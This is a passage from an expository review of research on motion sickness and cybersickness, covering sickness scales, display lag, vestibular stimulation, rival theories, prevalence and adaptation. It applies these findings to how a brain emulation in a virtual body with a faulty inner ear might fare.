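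Suppose one user takes off a headset with moderate eyestrain and difficulty focusing (2 each), slight headache, fatigue and blurred vision (1 each), and no nausea. These scores add up to 7 under the eye heading. Difficulty focusing and blurred vision count again under disorientation, adding 3, so the total is 10 × 3.74 = 37.4. A second user has only severe nausea, which scores 3 under each of two headings, so the total is 6 × 3.74 = 22.4, lower than the first user's even though only the second user feels sick.

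Even the nausea score includes sweating and difficulty concentrating, so someone who is slightly hot and slightly distracted under a headset can score 19.1 without feeling nauseous. Sore eyes may also have a separate cause. *Effectiveness of Vestibular Rehabilitation for Oculomotor Symptoms and Disorientation*, a trial of balance exercises, links them to headsets making the eyes converge on a near object while the lenses focus at another distance. It attributes disorientation to changes in how the brain combines the senses. An emulation would have the eye problem only if its designers had simulated the lenses.

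*Cybersickness in Virtual Reality Questionnaire (CSQ-VR)* (2023) compares the SSQ with two scales designed for headsets. One of these, the Virtual Reality Sickness Questionnaire, dropped the nausea items, which is odd because headset users report more nausea and disorientation than users of older simulators do.

Other scales use a single number, so people can answer during the session. On the Fast Motion Sickness scale, users give a number from 0 to 20 about once a minute, based on nausea, stomach trouble and general discomfort. These ratings are often more informative about nausea than an SSQ total taken at the end.

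### Changing the signal from the inner ear

In galvanic vestibular stimulation, electrodes behind the ears pass a weak current that makes the vestibular nerves fire faster or slower. The person feels a tilt or sway that the body is not making. This is the nearest thing in a living person to editing one stream of an emulation's input.

Allred, Gopinath and Clark (2025), in *Validating sensory conflict theory and mitigating motion sickness in humans*, used it at the University of Colorado Boulder. Lucchesi, in *A Sensory Conflict May be What Causes Motion Sickness*, describes the procedure. Each participant came to the laboratory three times, sat on a sled in the dark and slid from side to side. The motion was the same on every visit, but the current differed. Sickness fell by 26 per cent with a pattern of current meant to relieve it and rose by 56 per cent with one meant to worsen it. If both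 figures share a baseline, people reported about twice as much sickness on the worse visit as on the better one (1.56/0.74 = 2.1).

Since the room was dark, a clash between eyes and inner ear cannot explain the difference. The unpleasantness of the electrodes cannot explain it either, because the two currents had opposite effects. The experiment therefore supports Reason's version of the theory over Claremont's. But the participants were really moving, and the emulation in the virtual room has no physical body.

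Flight simulators come closer, because the picture moves while the body stays still. Cevette, Stepanek and colleagues (2012), in *Oculo-Vestibular Recoupling Using Galvanic Vestibular Stimulation to Mitigate Simulator Sickness*, matched the current to the moving scene, so that the inner ear signalled something like the motion in the picture. Scores for stomach symptoms fell from 17 to 6.3 per cent. Pradhan, Galvan-Garza and colleagues later tried the method on 20 people in a virtual-reality flight simulator. They also flew slightly better with it, passing through an average of 17 gates, compared with 15.5 without it.

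The current is a crude substitute for the missing signal, because it excites the nerves from the canals and the otoliths together, which no real movement does. If it can still reduce stomach symptoms by more than half, an emulation's designers might not need a perfect inner ear to get most of the benefit.

In experiments reviewed in *Chewing gum reduces visually induced motion sickness*, a randomly varying current or vibration of the skull also made people less sick from moving pictures. The suggested reason is that the brain relies less on the inner ear when its signals become unreliable, and chewing may work in the same way. A more recent experiment at the University of Waterloo in Canada, described below, got the opposite result.

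### When the picture lags behind the head

A headset measures where the head is pointing and redraws the scene to match, and this takes time. While the head turns, the picture shows the view from where the head was a moment ago. The size of the error is roughly

difference = head speed × lag.

When the head turns at 100 degrees per second, a lag of 5 milliseconds puts the picture half a degree behind, and a lag of 250 milliseconds puts it 25 degrees behind. Golding (2006), in *Motion sickness susceptibility*, notes that the vestibulo-ocular reflex responds within about 10 milliseconds, so people can easily notice lags not much longer than that. A lag of 48 milliseconds, which puts the picture about 5 degrees behind at the same head speed, has been enough to make users sick.

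Palmisano, Allison and Kim (2020), in *Cybersickness in Head-Mounted Displays*, propose that this difference between virtual and physical head position causes cybersickness in headsets, chiefly when it is large and keeps changing. UNSW (2020) describes an experiment in which 30 people moved about a virtual space in a headset. The headset's normal lag was under 5 milliseconds, and the researchers added more. The difference in head position accounted for how likely people were to get sick and how sick they got. Palmisano, Allison and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in virtual and physical head orientation predict sickness*, found the same link with added lags of up to 222 milliseconds.

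*Effects of Constant and Time-Varying Display Lag on DVP and Cybersickness* compared a constant delay of 250 milliseconds, a delay that switched between 0 and 250 milliseconds every five seconds, and a delay that varied at random. All three made people sicker than the control condition did, and to a similar degree. This counts against the idea that a brain can learn to adapt to a regular fault but not an irregular one, although the laboratory sessions may have been too short for that learning. The switching delay was present only half the time but made people about as sick as the constant one, so the changes themselves may have added to the sickness.

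*Testing the ‘differences in virtual and physical head pose’*, from the same line of work, tested Bles and Bos's claim that only errors about the vertical make people sick. In the experiment, 32 people either nodded or turned their heads from side to side in a large virtual room while the researchers added lag on one axis. If Bles and Bos were right, laggy turns should have been nearly harmless, but they made people about as sick as laggy nods did. It would therefore have been a mistake for an engineer to put off simulating turns because of the subjective-vertical model.

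Golding also repeats three rules that Stott proposed in 1986, which work well as a short specification for a virtual body. When the head moves one way, the visible scene must move the other way. When the head tilts, the direction of gravity must change to match. Any sustained acceleration must average out at normal gravity, pointing down. On Stott's account, software that broke any of these rules would make its user sick.

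A slow body simulator might delay all of an emulation's senses equally. A headset cannot do this, because it delays only the picture while the user's own inner ear stays on time. The emulation's eyes, inner ear and joints would agree with one another but lag behind the signals that the brain had predicted from its own commands. This lag counts as conflict in Oman's equations, but the headset experiments do not test it.

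### Walking, steering and the width of the view

Most virtual-reality users travel by pushing a joystick, so they see themselves move while they sit or stand still. If this sensory conflict causes the sickness, physically walking should reduce it. Gallagher and Ferrè (2018), in *Cybersickness*, found only a few experiments on this, with inconsistent results. Llorach and colleagues (2014) found much more sickness when people steered with a game controller than when they walked and the system tracked them. Peck and colleagues (2011) found no difference in sickness between free walking, walking in place and using a joystick.

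Walking in place is the condition most like the emulation's. The brain sends walking commands and the legs signal steps, but the inner ear senses no forward acceleration. If walking in place reliably caused more nausea than real walking, that would be direct evidence that a frozen inner ear could be a problem. Peck's result does not show this, but it does not show that the missing signals are harmless either, because people who walk in a headset also turn and bob their heads more, and each head movement can introduce errors in the picture.

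The evidence on what people see is more consistent. *Visual Factors in Cybersickness* (2025), a meta-analysis of 97 studies, found that sickness is reduced by narrowing the view at its edges and by keeping a background fixed while the rest of the scene moves. Scenes that oscillate or move in several directions at once make it worse. *BalanceVR* (2023) mentions that designers have even used a virtual nose as a fixed object. These findings fit the conflict theory, since the edges of the view contribute strongly to vection. But *Peripheral Teleportation* (2025), which describes one such fixed reference, points out that the main rival theory also predicts that stable references help. The results are therefore poor evidence for choosing between the theories, though they are useful to designers.

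People's beliefs about the motion may also matter. Nooij, Bockisch and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond sensory conflict*, put participants on a chair inside a large drum and told them that either could rotate. In fact only the drum turned, which made many of them feel that they were turning. Sickness was correlated with the gap between the motion people felt and the motion they thought was real. Together with general susceptibility, that gap accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in sickness. Participants may have based their beliefs partly on how they felt, so the direction of cause is uncertain. If belief does matter, an emulation that treated the virtual room as its real surroundings might feel better than one that kept thinking of itself as a program on a motionless computer.

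### Bodies that do not match

The software can also create a mismatch between what the emulation sees and what it feels below the neck. The emulation might see its arm on the table while the signals from its muscles and joints indicate that the arm is in its lap.

*Fitted avatars* (2023), a paper on fitting virtual skeletons to real people, divides the sense of having a virtual body into the feelings of being inside it, controlling its movements, and owning it. The feeling of ownership depends heavily on seeing the body from a first-person view. When the avatar drifts away from the real body, people tend to move their own limbs until the two line up again.

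*Body Ownership Affects the Processing of Sensorimotor Contingencies in Virtual Reality* (2025) used an obvious mismatch between participants' movements and those of their avatars. Participants sat in a real chair, matched by a virtual one in the same place, facing a virtual arcade machine. In one condition, the avatar's trunk, elbows and hands moved as theirs did, and a shiny sign on the machine reflected the movements. In the other, the avatar leaned back and kept its arms on the armrests whatever they did. The researchers wanted to vary how strongly participants felt that the body was theirs, and a still avatar in a different posture would be a poor way to do that if it regularly made people ill.

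This evidence is indirect, because experiments on avatars usually measure ownership and control, not nausea. A proper test would keep the picture in perfect agreement with the inner ear, displace only the avatar's limbs, and ask participants about nausea every minute. On present evidence, a mismatch between seen and felt limbs mainly weakens body ownership, and there is no good reason to think it causes nausea by itself. The theories mostly support this conclusion. The subjective-vertical model predicts no sickness, because the position of the arms doesn't affect the direction of gravity. Oman's model allows for some sickness, but only if the brain is sensitive to conflict between seen and felt limb positions.

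The neck is probably an exception, because the brainstem uses its signals to cancel the sensation of head movements a person makes themselves. An emulation with a misplaced arm would more likely feel that the arm belonged to someone else than feel nauseated.

### Sensory reweighting

If two senses disagree, the brain can trust one more than the other. Suppose the eyes signal a turn of speed v and the canals a turn of speed b, with error variances V and B. The most accurate combined estimate is

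(v/V + b/B) / (1/V + 1/B).

If an emulation turns at 90 degrees per second while its canals signal no rotation, a brain that weights eyes and canals equally will estimate 45 degrees per second. If the brain has learned to treat the canals as nine times noisier than the eyes, it will estimate 81, which is nearly right. Gallagher and Ferrè describe experiments in which macaques weighted their senses similarly, relying more on the inner ear to judge their heading when researchers made the moving picture less reliable.

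Several experiments at Waterloo have tested whether people get less sick if they change how much they rely on each sense. *Recalibrating Reality* (Izadi Sokhtabandani, 2026) reports three. In the first, people set a line to vertical before and after playing a virtual-reality game. After intense play, they set it closer to the direction of gravity and further from the axis of their own bodies, and those who shifted more reported less sickness. The second used a letter-like figure that people identify differently depending on which way seems up. The group as a whole did not shift, but people who relied more on vision after playing had been sicker.

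The third experiment tested whether the reweighting could be caused deliberately. A random current made the inner ear less reliable, in the hope that the brain would stop relying on it and people would feel better. Instead, they felt worse, and more of them dropped out. This contradicts the earlier successes with noisy stimulation, though the strength of the current or the task may explain the difference. The Waterloo result is a reason for caution about filling an emulation's missing vestibular stream with noise so that it learns to ignore the stream.

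Goar and Barnett-Cowan, in *Vestibulomotor Weighting Associated with Cybersickness in Virtual Reality* (2026), measured how much people's balance depends on the inner ear. Thirty-eight young adults stood on a force plate and rode a virtual rollercoaster while a random current stimulated their vestibular nerves. The more closely a person's sway followed the current, the more their balance relied on the inner ear. From the start, sway followed the current more closely in people who later had to stop early than in people who stayed well. During the ride, the sick participants' sway became less tied to the current, which looks like reweighting, but the change came too late or was too weak to prevent their sickness.

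Everyone in this study received the current, which may have helped to make the people whose balance depends on the inner ear sick, because they would have felt a bigger disturbance from the electrodes. Still, the study suggests that a faulty inner ear would trouble some emulated people much more than others, depending on the habits of balance they kept from life.

The brain can change how much it relies on each sense within a single session. Bonnard, Doat and colleagues (2025), in *Visual and vestibular reweighting after cyber‐ and space‐sickness*, found that the vestibulo-ocular reflex was 12 per cent weaker after virtual reality, which they took as a sign that the brain was relying less on the inner ear. Izadi Sokhtabandani's first experiment seems to point the other way, since people's sense of the vertical moved closer to the direction of gravity. Both results could be right, because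 the reflex depends mostly on the semicircular canals and the sense of the vertical mostly on the otoliths.

It is less clear whether reweighting protects people. The first two Waterloo experiments found only a correlation, and people who felt well may have looked around more and so adjusted more. The only experiment that tried to force reweighting made people feel worse.

### Unstable posture

Riccio and Stoffregen argued in 1991 that people get sick because they cannot control their posture, not because their senses conflict. In their view, a person on a rolling deck or in front of a moving scene first becomes unstable, because the usual ways of staying upright stop working, and then feels ill until new ones replace them.

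The best test is to measure how steadily people stand before they try a simulation, so that sickness from it cannot have caused any unsteadiness. *Display lag effects on postural stability and cybersickness* (2024) did this with 50 people, then gave them simulations with different amounts of lag. Those who were naturally less steady were significantly more likely to get sick.

Other results give the theory less support. According to Golding's review, there is limited evidence that postural stability is a major predictor of susceptibility. Weech, Varghese and Barnett-Cowan (2018), in *Estimating the sensorimotor components of cybersickness*, tested the balance, vection and vestibular sensitivity of 30 people before a session in virtual reality. Together, the measures predicted 37 per cent of the variation in sickness. The strongest single predictor was how much people swayed while a moving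 scene gave them the illusion of motion, and those who swayed more got less sick (a correlation of −0.53).

Conflict theorists reply that sway and sickness have a common cause. A picture that contradicts the inner ear makes it harder to stand, so unsteadiness and nausea appear together without one causing the other. In Goar and Barnett-Cowan's experiment, sideways sway rose by 29 per cent in the people who had to stop and fell by 30 per cent in those who stayed well, which is consistent with both theories. *Just Roll with It* (2025) notes that drivers lean into bends and rarely get sick. Both theories can explain this too, one by better control of the body and the other by better prediction of the motion. Even the Colorado sled experiment does not quite settle the dispute, because a current behind the ears also disturbs balance.

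An experiment on an emulation could decide between the two theories. If the virtual body had realistic physics and had to hold itself up, a frozen inner ear would make it sway, and both theories would predict sickness. But if the software kept the body upright automatically, as games often do with their characters, the emulation could not lose its balance however wrong its senses were. Riccio and Stoffregen's theory seems to predict that it would then stay well, while the conflict theory predicts that it would get sick. Nobody can run this experiment properly on a person, because even someone strapped into a chair still has to balance their head.

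### Strained eyes

Ebenholtz proposed in 1992 that the nausea originates in the control of eye movements. A moving scene makes the eyes work hard to hold the image steady, and on this view the strain on the eye muscles causes the nausea.

Negi, Miellet and colleagues (2025), in *Suppression of the vestibulo-ocular reflex (VOR) increases cybersickness*, tested this with two kinds of scene: one that stayed still in space as the head turned, as a real room does, and one that moved with the head. People got sicker with the second kind, which requires them to suppress the VOR to look at it steadily.

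Conflict theorists can easily reply that a scene fixed to the head breaks Stott's first rule completely. When the head turns, the inner ear signals the turn, but the picture does not shift at all. The experiment increases the strain and the conflict together, so it cannot show which one causes the nausea.

In *Gaze Under Strain*, Demirseren, Komogortsev and Raju (2026) tracked the eye movements of 19 people who steered through a virtual environment for up to 20 minutes and rated their discomfort every minute. As discomfort rose, people held their gaze on one spot for shorter periods, and this link grew stronger as the session went on. Unsteady gaze could be a cause of the discomfort or a result of it. Golding mentions two facts that count against eye strain as the main cause. Blindfolded people get sick from real motion, although their eyes still move behind the blindfold, and differences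 in the vestibulo-ocular reflex do not reliably predict who is susceptible.

In the virtual room, the eye-strain and conflict theories make the same prediction. With the canals stuck at rest, the reflex would not fire, and the emulation would have to steady every image by visual tracking alone. If it closed its eyes, it would have nothing to track and the strain should stop, but a nod would still produce the wrong vestibular signal, so the conflict theory predicts some nausea even in the dark. If Ebenholtz was right, leaving out the feedback from the eye muscles would also protect the emulation.

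### Poison, and other reasons for nausea

In 1977, Treisman proposed a reason why sensory conflict causes nausea in particular, and his hypothesis is compatible with the conflict theory. Poisons that affect the nervous system upset balance, vision and the sense of the body. An animal that vomits when these signals conflict may expel the rest of a poison before absorbing it. In Golding's account, this response is a backup for the chemical detectors in the gut and brainstem, and ships and headsets trigger it by accident.

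The best evidence comes from a 1983 experiment in which Money and Cheung removed animals' inner ears on both sides and found that the animals vomited less in response to toxins. There would be no obvious reason for this if the inner ear served only balance and vision. Golding adds that even fish can get seasick in transport tanks, and that people prone to motion sickness are also prone to nausea from toxins, chemotherapy and surgery. The last point is weak support, as Golding acknowledges, because such people may just have a more excitable vomiting pathway.

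Yates and colleagues (1998) argued instead that motion sickness comes from the misfiring of reflexes that keep blood pressure steady when the body moves. In one centrifuge experiment, blood flow to the brain did fall before people felt nauseous. But people who have lost both inner ears adjust their blood pressure less than half a second late when tilted, which suggests that those reflexes are not very important. Balaban (1999) thought the nausea might be like referred pain, with signals from the balance organs and the gut meeting in the brainstem so that the brain mistakes one for the other. Guedry and colleagues (1998) suggested that the nausea is a punishment that discourages clumsy ways of moving. Golding (2006) thought the balance of evidence favoured Treisman's explanation.

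If Treisman was right, an emulation would inherit the nausea response along with the rest of the brain. Knowing that a program cannot swallow poison would not help, just as sailors get seasick even though they know they have not been poisoned. The hypothesis also predicts more nausea than the avatar experiments seem to show. Golding's version includes disturbed signals from the limbs among the triggers, so people should feel at least slightly sick when they reach forward while their virtual body lounges.

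Under the blood-pressure account, an emulation with a constant simulated blood supply would avoid nausea if nausea requires an actual drop in blood flow to the brain. If activity in the reflex circuits is enough, the emulation would still become nauseated, because the brain model would contain those circuits.

### Short sessions and willing volunteers

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and tested a few dozen people. They are good at showing what starts the sickness, but they are too short to show how it ends.

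The participants were also not representative, since they had agreed to be made sick and most were young. *Usability, User Experience, and Acceptability of the Trail Making Test* (2026) cites a review of cybersickness in older adults that found mostly minor symptoms, but the studies reviewed had small samples, weak designs and inconsistent reporting. The paper also notes that past motion sickness was the strongest predictor of sickness on a virtual rollercoaster, and that in another study an apparent sex difference disappeared after researchers accounted for gaming experience. A person's reaction to the same motion is fairly repeatable, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 according to Golding, but correlations between different kinds of motion can be very low. Someone who had never been carsick could therefore still be very sensitive to a frozen inner ear as an emulation.

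Self-report is the only direct measure of nausea, and it is open to suggestion. In most of these experiments, participants could tell whether the picture lagged or the scene moved with their heads, and could guess what the researchers expected. The sled experiment is better in this respect because the motion never changed, so people had little besides how they felt to base their reports on.

Volunteers can also stop, and those who do are usually the sickest. Goar and Barnett-Cowan defined severe sickness as stopping early, and in the third Waterloo experiment more people dropped out of the harsher condition. When the worst affected leave, the later ratings come only from people who can tolerate the experience, so the average understates the sickness. An emulation might be unable to leave its virtual body unless its operators had built a way to do so, and these experiments have no data from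 people who had to continue.

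## Records of use and long exposure: how common the sickness is and whether it fades

Most laboratory experiments test too few people for too short a time to show how many users get sick and whether they are still sick a week later.

### How many people get sick

Gottsacker, Bruder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Lab*, tested 263 people at home on their own headsets, using VERA, a platform that sends virtual-reality experiments to participants over the internet. Participants sat in the cart of a virtual fairground ride that sped up every 30 seconds for up to eight minutes. They also rated their sickness every 30 seconds from 0 to 10, where 10 meant severe sickness, such as nausea leading to vomiting. The ride ended for anyone who chose 10, and 130 people (49 per cent) did, about half of them within four minutes.

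The ride's designers meant it to be sickening, and most applications are milder. In *Feasibility of virtual reality-based simulation for neonatal resuscitation training*, 28.6 per cent of trainees reported discomfort, compared with 40.5 per cent of an earlier American group. In *Virtual Reality experiments in the field*, 13 of 53 people had symptoms, mostly vertigo, after a public-speaking task or a nature scene. *Cybersickness in current-generation virtual reality head-mounted displays* (Caserman, Garcia-Agundez and colleagues, 2021) repeats a much higher estimate from earlier research, that 60 to 95 per cent of users have at least some symptoms. Part of the gap arises because this estimate includes people whose eyes were only slightly tired.

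The share of people who stop early is a firmer measure, but it varies even more. Caserman and colleagues give 6 to 12.9 per cent as the usual range. A review cited in *EFFECTIVENESS AND ADVERSE EFFECTS OF IMMERSIVE TECHNOLOGIES USED FOR REHABILITATION* found a mean of 15.6 per cent across 46 experiments. In *Consumption of a diet high in fat and sugar*, a navigation experiment at the University of Sydney, 47 of the 120 students did not finish because of motion sickness. In one experiment that Caserman and colleagues list, 13 of 14 people quit a virtual rollercoaster, while in many others nobody quit. Stopping early depends more on what people see and do in the headset than on wearing one.

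None of these situations matches the emulation in the virtual room. The fairground ride resembles it in that the scene moves while the inner ear signals no motion, but walking across a room is much gentler than riding in a spinning cart.

### Who is missing from the figures

Of the 912 people who filled in the first VERA questionnaire, only 381 opened the virtual experience. The recruitment notice had said the experience was meant to make them sick, so people who knew they were susceptible had reason to stay away. Participants also had to own a headset, and someone who feels ill in every game probably doesn't buy one or keep it for long. Both kinds of selection make the 49 per cent figure too low for the general population.

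The warning may also have raised the figure. Expecting to be sick was the strongest predictor of sickness in the analysis, and Gottsacker and colleagues cite experiments in which a warning by itself made people sicker. The rise in symptoms was also smaller in older participants, by 0.65 points on the SSQ for each additional year of age, which would come to 26 points between a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old. Many laboratory samples consist of students, so they may overstate the sickness of older users.

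Dropout during the ride was a small problem in the VERA study, because reaching the top rating counted as a result, and only four people quit while the ride was moving. But the Sydney experiment's navigation results don't include the 47 students who got sick.

The bias is more serious when researchers ask whether sickness fades over repeated sessions. Suppose half of 100 people are too sick to finish the first session, and two thirds of those 50 never return. Even if nobody adapts, about 17 of the 67 people who come back will be too sick to finish, so the failure rate will have fallen from a half to a quarter.

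### After the headset comes off

Zielasko, Rehling and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Immerse and Drive?*, put 30 people on the same fairground ride in a laboratory and followed them until 90 minutes after it began. For comparison, the same people rested on another day. The researchers stopped the ride when a participant's sickness rating reached 7. They report that 70 per cent of participants stopped early because of nausea, though Gottsacker and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, counted 16 of 30 who reached that limit. The rest of those who stopped early may have given up before reaching it.

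Nausea rose most, then fell steadily in all but one participant. In 10 of the 30 people, eye symptoms, disorientation or both peaked after the first questionnaire, in a few cases only at the end of the 90 minutes. A memory test after 35 minutes may have contributed to these late symptoms. The average total score took the full 90 minutes to return to the level of the rest day, and cortisol, a stress hormone, was then still almost three times its starting level.

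*Examination of Cybersickness in Virtual Reality* (2023) also found that nausea dropped substantially as soon as people removed the headset. Estimates of how long the remaining symptoms can last vary. *Uncovering EEG Patterns Consistently Associated with Cybersickness Discomfort* (Yau, Center and colleagues, 2025) cites a range of 10 minutes to four hours, and some reviews give 12 hours. Zielasko and colleagues describe one experiment in which 14 per cent of participants still had strong after-effects 40 minutes later, and a study of pilots in which 4.6 per cent reported symptoms a day after simulator training. The Navigation Lab's *Cybersickness Research*, a summary of work at Iowa State University, lists recovery as a subject for upcoming studies, including whether the same traits predict who gets sick and who recovers slowly.

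Users can feel well again before their brains have fully recovered. Caserman and colleagues report that symptoms usually disappear within about 15 minutes but return abruptly and severely if the user re-enters virtual reality. Oman's model, which includes both fast and slow averaging, predicts this pattern.

### Longer sessions and repeated ones

Sickness generally gets worse during a single session. Zielasko and colleagues cite a study of fighter pilots whose symptoms rose steadily over three hours in virtual reality, and a two-hour experiment in which symptoms levelled off after 75 minutes but did not subside.

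In *Just Roll with It*, each extra minute in the headset raised the odds of a worse sickness rating by 11 per cent, while repeated exposure cut those odds by 75 per cent. If the increases compound, about 13 extra minutes would raise the odds nearly fourfold (1.11¹³ ≈ 3.9), roughly cancelling the benefit of repeated exposure. Someone could therefore adapt over several sessions and still get sick during a long one.

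In *Cybersickness Abatement from Repeated Exposure to VR with Reduced Discomfort* (2025), Doty, Kelly and colleagues had students play a dinosaur game for up to 20 minutes a day. On the first three days, the game blacked out the edges of the view during movement, which makes it less sickening. On the fourth day, the students played a new chapter with the full view. A separate group played that chapter once, without practice.

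| Session | SSQ nausea score afterwards | Discomfort at 20 minutes (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, narrowed view | 48.3 | 4.4 |
| Day 2, narrowed view | 32.8 | 3.2 |
| Day 3, narrowed view | 26.4 | 2.3 |
| Day 4, full view | 23.6 | 2.5 |
| Single session, full view | 53.7 | 5.6 |

Nausea fell by 45 per cent in three days, after less than an hour of play. With the full view, people who had practised had less than half as much nausea as newcomers. Their discomfort still rose during every session, though, and they improved more on the second day than on the third. These figures cover the 34 of 56 participants who finished. Most of those who dropped out cited scheduling, and as a group they had been no sicker on the first day than those who stayed, which makes it less likely that nausea fell only because the sickest people left.

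An earlier experiment at the same university removed the comfort settings. According to Neuroscience News' *How People Adapt to Cybersickness From Virtual Reality*, half the participants felt too sick to finish the first session, and this later fell to a quarter. Iowa State University's *Iowa State Researchers explore how people adapt to cybersickness from virtual reality* reports that the study involved 150 students and three 20-minute sessions in a week. Women and people prone to motion sickness had more trouble adapting. A quarter is still a large share, but an hour of practice is very short compared with a sea voyage. *Cybersickness Following Repeated Exposure to DOME and HMD Virtual Environments*, on a NASA study of 61 people, likewise reports that most individuals adapt, which implies that some don't.

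### A week at a virtual desk

*Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (2022) reports the longest exposure of a whole group to a headset. Sixteen university employees and researchers did their ordinary work in a headset for five eight-hour days, and at a normal screen for another five. Their sickness scores (SSQ) averaged 34.3 in the headset and 9.2 at the screen. The difference was statistically significant every day and did not change significantly over the week. Two other participants dropped out on the first day with migraine, nausea and anxiety.

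This is weak evidence for lasting nausea, though. The participants looked at a virtual browser window above a virtual desk, which gives hardly any illusion of movement. The score also includes headache and tired eyes, and a heavy headset with blurry text could account for much of it. The participants went home every evening, so their exposure was not continuous. Caserman and colleagues list one case of longer exposure, in which a 37-year-old man spent 24 hours in virtual reality in two-hour stretches with breaks. He scored 56 for the first stretch, but a single case cannot show how the sickness changes over time in other people.

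### Ships, rotating rooms, orbit and prisms

The best records of exposure that continues day and night come from outside virtual reality. Most people at sea recover within two to four days, and the usual estimate is that about 5 per cent never adapt. The estimate is rough, partly because sailors who are ill on every voyage tend to find other work, so researchers who question crews miss them. Large surveys of passengers do not help much. Lawther and Griffin questioned 20,029 ferry passengers in the 1980s and found that 7 per cent had vomited, but the crossings lasted only hours, too short to show who would adapt over days.

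In the 1960s, Graybiel and colleagues at the US Navy's laboratory in Pensacola, Florida, had volunteers live in a windowless room that turned continuously. The turning itself soon becomes imperceptible, because the signal from the canals fades. The trouble starts when people tilt their heads, which moves the canals into a different plane and makes them signal a turn that isn't happening. For a quick tilt through an angle θ in a room that turns at speed ω, the size of the false signal is

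2ω sin(θ/2).

A tilt of 30 degrees feels like an extra turn of about 31 degrees per second at 10 revolutions per minute (60 degrees per second), but only about 3 degrees per second at one revolution per minute.

Symptoms were worse at higher speeds. At one revolution per minute, even susceptible people had few symptoms or none. At three, they had symptoms but could work. At 5.4, only people with low susceptibility did well, and they were almost free of symptoms by the second day. At 10, four Navy aviators lived in the room for 12 days and improved considerably, but they had not fully adapted by the end. This is the clearest record of healthy brains failing to adapt fully to a regular, continuous mismatch in more than a week. Graybiel's group later found that raising the speed in small steps over several weeks could largely prevent overt sickness at 10 revolutions per minute.

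Weightlessness changes the otoliths' signals in every astronaut. Davis and colleagues reported in 1988 that 57 of 85 astronauts (67 per cent) got sick on their first space shuttle flight, and 13 per cent of the 85 were severely sick. Most of those who got sick felt better within about three days. Illness beyond the first week has been rare, but astronauts are highly selected, and many took drugs for their symptoms.

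Inverting and reversing prisms are closest to a software fault, since they change only the rule that connects head movements to the picture. In the 1890s, Stratton spent eight days wearing lenses that turned his view upside down and reported some nausea early on, which faded. In 1976, to study eye movements, Gonshor and Melvill Jones had four adults wear prisms that swapped left and right for 2, 6, 7 and 27 days. By the end of a week, the gain of the vestibulo-ocular reflex had dropped to about a quarter of normal, so the brain had largely switched off a reflex that now made the image less stable.

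Groups this small cannot show how many people would fail to adapt. Even if all four prism wearers had adapted perfectly, the true failure rate could still be one half, because at that rate all four people in a group would adapt one time in 16.

### What habituation needs

People adapt only if the mismatch continues or recurs. In an experiment by Howarth and Hodder, cited by Doty and colleagues, sickness fell consistently over ten daily sessions of 20 minutes, and the number of sessions mattered more than the time between them. The narrowed view in the dinosaur game and the slow steps in the rotating room both let people adapt while they felt fairly well. Designers could introduce an emulation to an imperfect body in the same way.

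People's own movements help the brain learn a new rule. In 1961 Held and Bossom had people wear prisms that shifted their view sideways. Those who walked about adapted, while those who were pushed along the same route in a wheelchair did not. Similarly, people who kept their heads still in the rotating room avoided the false signals but did not adapt to them.

Sickness can nevertheless fade without much active movement. Passengers recover in their bunks, and Doty and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who sat through a virtual rollercoaster on two days were less sick on the second. They suggest that people may improve because they control their posture better, play more skilfully or feel less anxious, as well as through the changes in expectation and sensitivity that Oman distinguished. Of these, only a change in expectation amounts to learning a rule, as Held and Bossom's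 walkers did.

For the sickness to fade, the mismatch must also be regular, as Oman's model implies. Waves are irregular, but the way gravity acts on the otoliths and the way a rolling cabin looks from inside stay the same throughout a voyage. Software could change these relations, for example by reversing the canals' signals at random every few minutes. None of the long records covers anything like that, so sailors' quick recovery is a poor guide to what would happen.

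Finally, the sickness can fade only if the brain is able to change. D. A. Robinson showed in 1976 that cats could no longer adjust the vestibulo-ocular reflex to reversing prisms after losing the part of the cerebellum that deals with balance. An emulation without synaptic changes would probably be as sick on its tenth day in a faulty body as on its first.

### How far the protection carries over

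Studies disagree about how specific the protection is. Palmisano and Constable (2024), in *Reductions in sickness with repeated exposure to HMD-based virtual reality*, found that it appeared limited to the game people had practised. Kelly, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersickness Abatement from Repeated Exposure Generalizes Across Experiences*, tested a climbing game, a puzzle game and a stealth game, and concluded that it carries over to other games. In the rollercoaster experiment, some people also played a climbing game on the first day, but this gave them no extra protection on the rollercoaster.

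The results may be compatible if people carry over the learned relation between movement and sensation. Two games in which a seated player pushes a joystick share that relation, even if one has dinosaurs and the other has puzzles. Climbing a cliff by the arms and riding in a cart have little of it in common. If so, an emulation would carry its adaptation between environments more easily than a gamer, because a frozen inner ear would be part of its body and the relation between its movements and its inner-ear signals would be the same everywhere.

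The same learning causes trouble when normal conditions return. When the Pensacola room stopped, people who had adapted to it felt illusory turns in the opposite direction as they moved their heads. The prism wearers' reflex took two to three weeks to recover its normal gain. Some astronauts get sick again after landing, more often after long missions. Repairing an emulation's inner ear after a month might therefore make the emulation sick again, and restoring the signal gradually would be kinder.

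### When the motion does not stop

Gordon and colleagues reported in 1995 that 72 per cent of 234 naval crew members had felt the ground sway after a voyage. The feeling usually passes within hours or a couple of days. In a few people it lasts longer, and doctors call this mal de débarquement syndrome, "the sickness of disembarking". The Bárány Society's criteria require a feeling of rocking, bobbing or swaying that starts within two days of the end of the motion and lasts more than two days. The society calls it persistent after a month, and it can continue for years.

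The syndrome differs from the lasting motion sickness that an emulation might have to fear. Nausea is not among the diagnostic criteria. Some patients have it, but the main complaints are a feeling of rocking, unsteadiness, tiredness and difficulty concentrating. The rocking also typically eases when the patient is back in a moving car or boat, whereas motion sickness would get worse there.

One explanation is that the brain adapted to the ship and failed to adapt back. Dai and colleagues tested a treatment based on this idea in 2014. They had 24 patients watch moving stripes while an experimenter rolled their heads from side to side at the speed of the rocking they felt. About a year later, 17 were still much better or fully recovered. The study had no sham treatment group, so expectation may account for part of the success.

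If the explanation is right, the syndrome shows that a false sense of motion can last for years in a healthy-looking brain with normal balance organs, mostly without severe nausea. It is not evidence that nausea would last that long. Clinic records can't show how likely the syndrome is, because people whose rocking stops after a week seldom see a specialist.

### Rest, sleep and the possibility of leaving

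Users of headsets can take them off, and nearly all do so long before they vomit. Doty and colleagues checked their participants at the start of each day and found no measurable symptoms left over from the day before, so their figures describe practice with full recovery between sessions. The experiment cannot show whether someone who stayed in the game for all four days would have adapted faster, because of the extra exposure, or become steadily more sensitive, as Oman's slow process would suggest.

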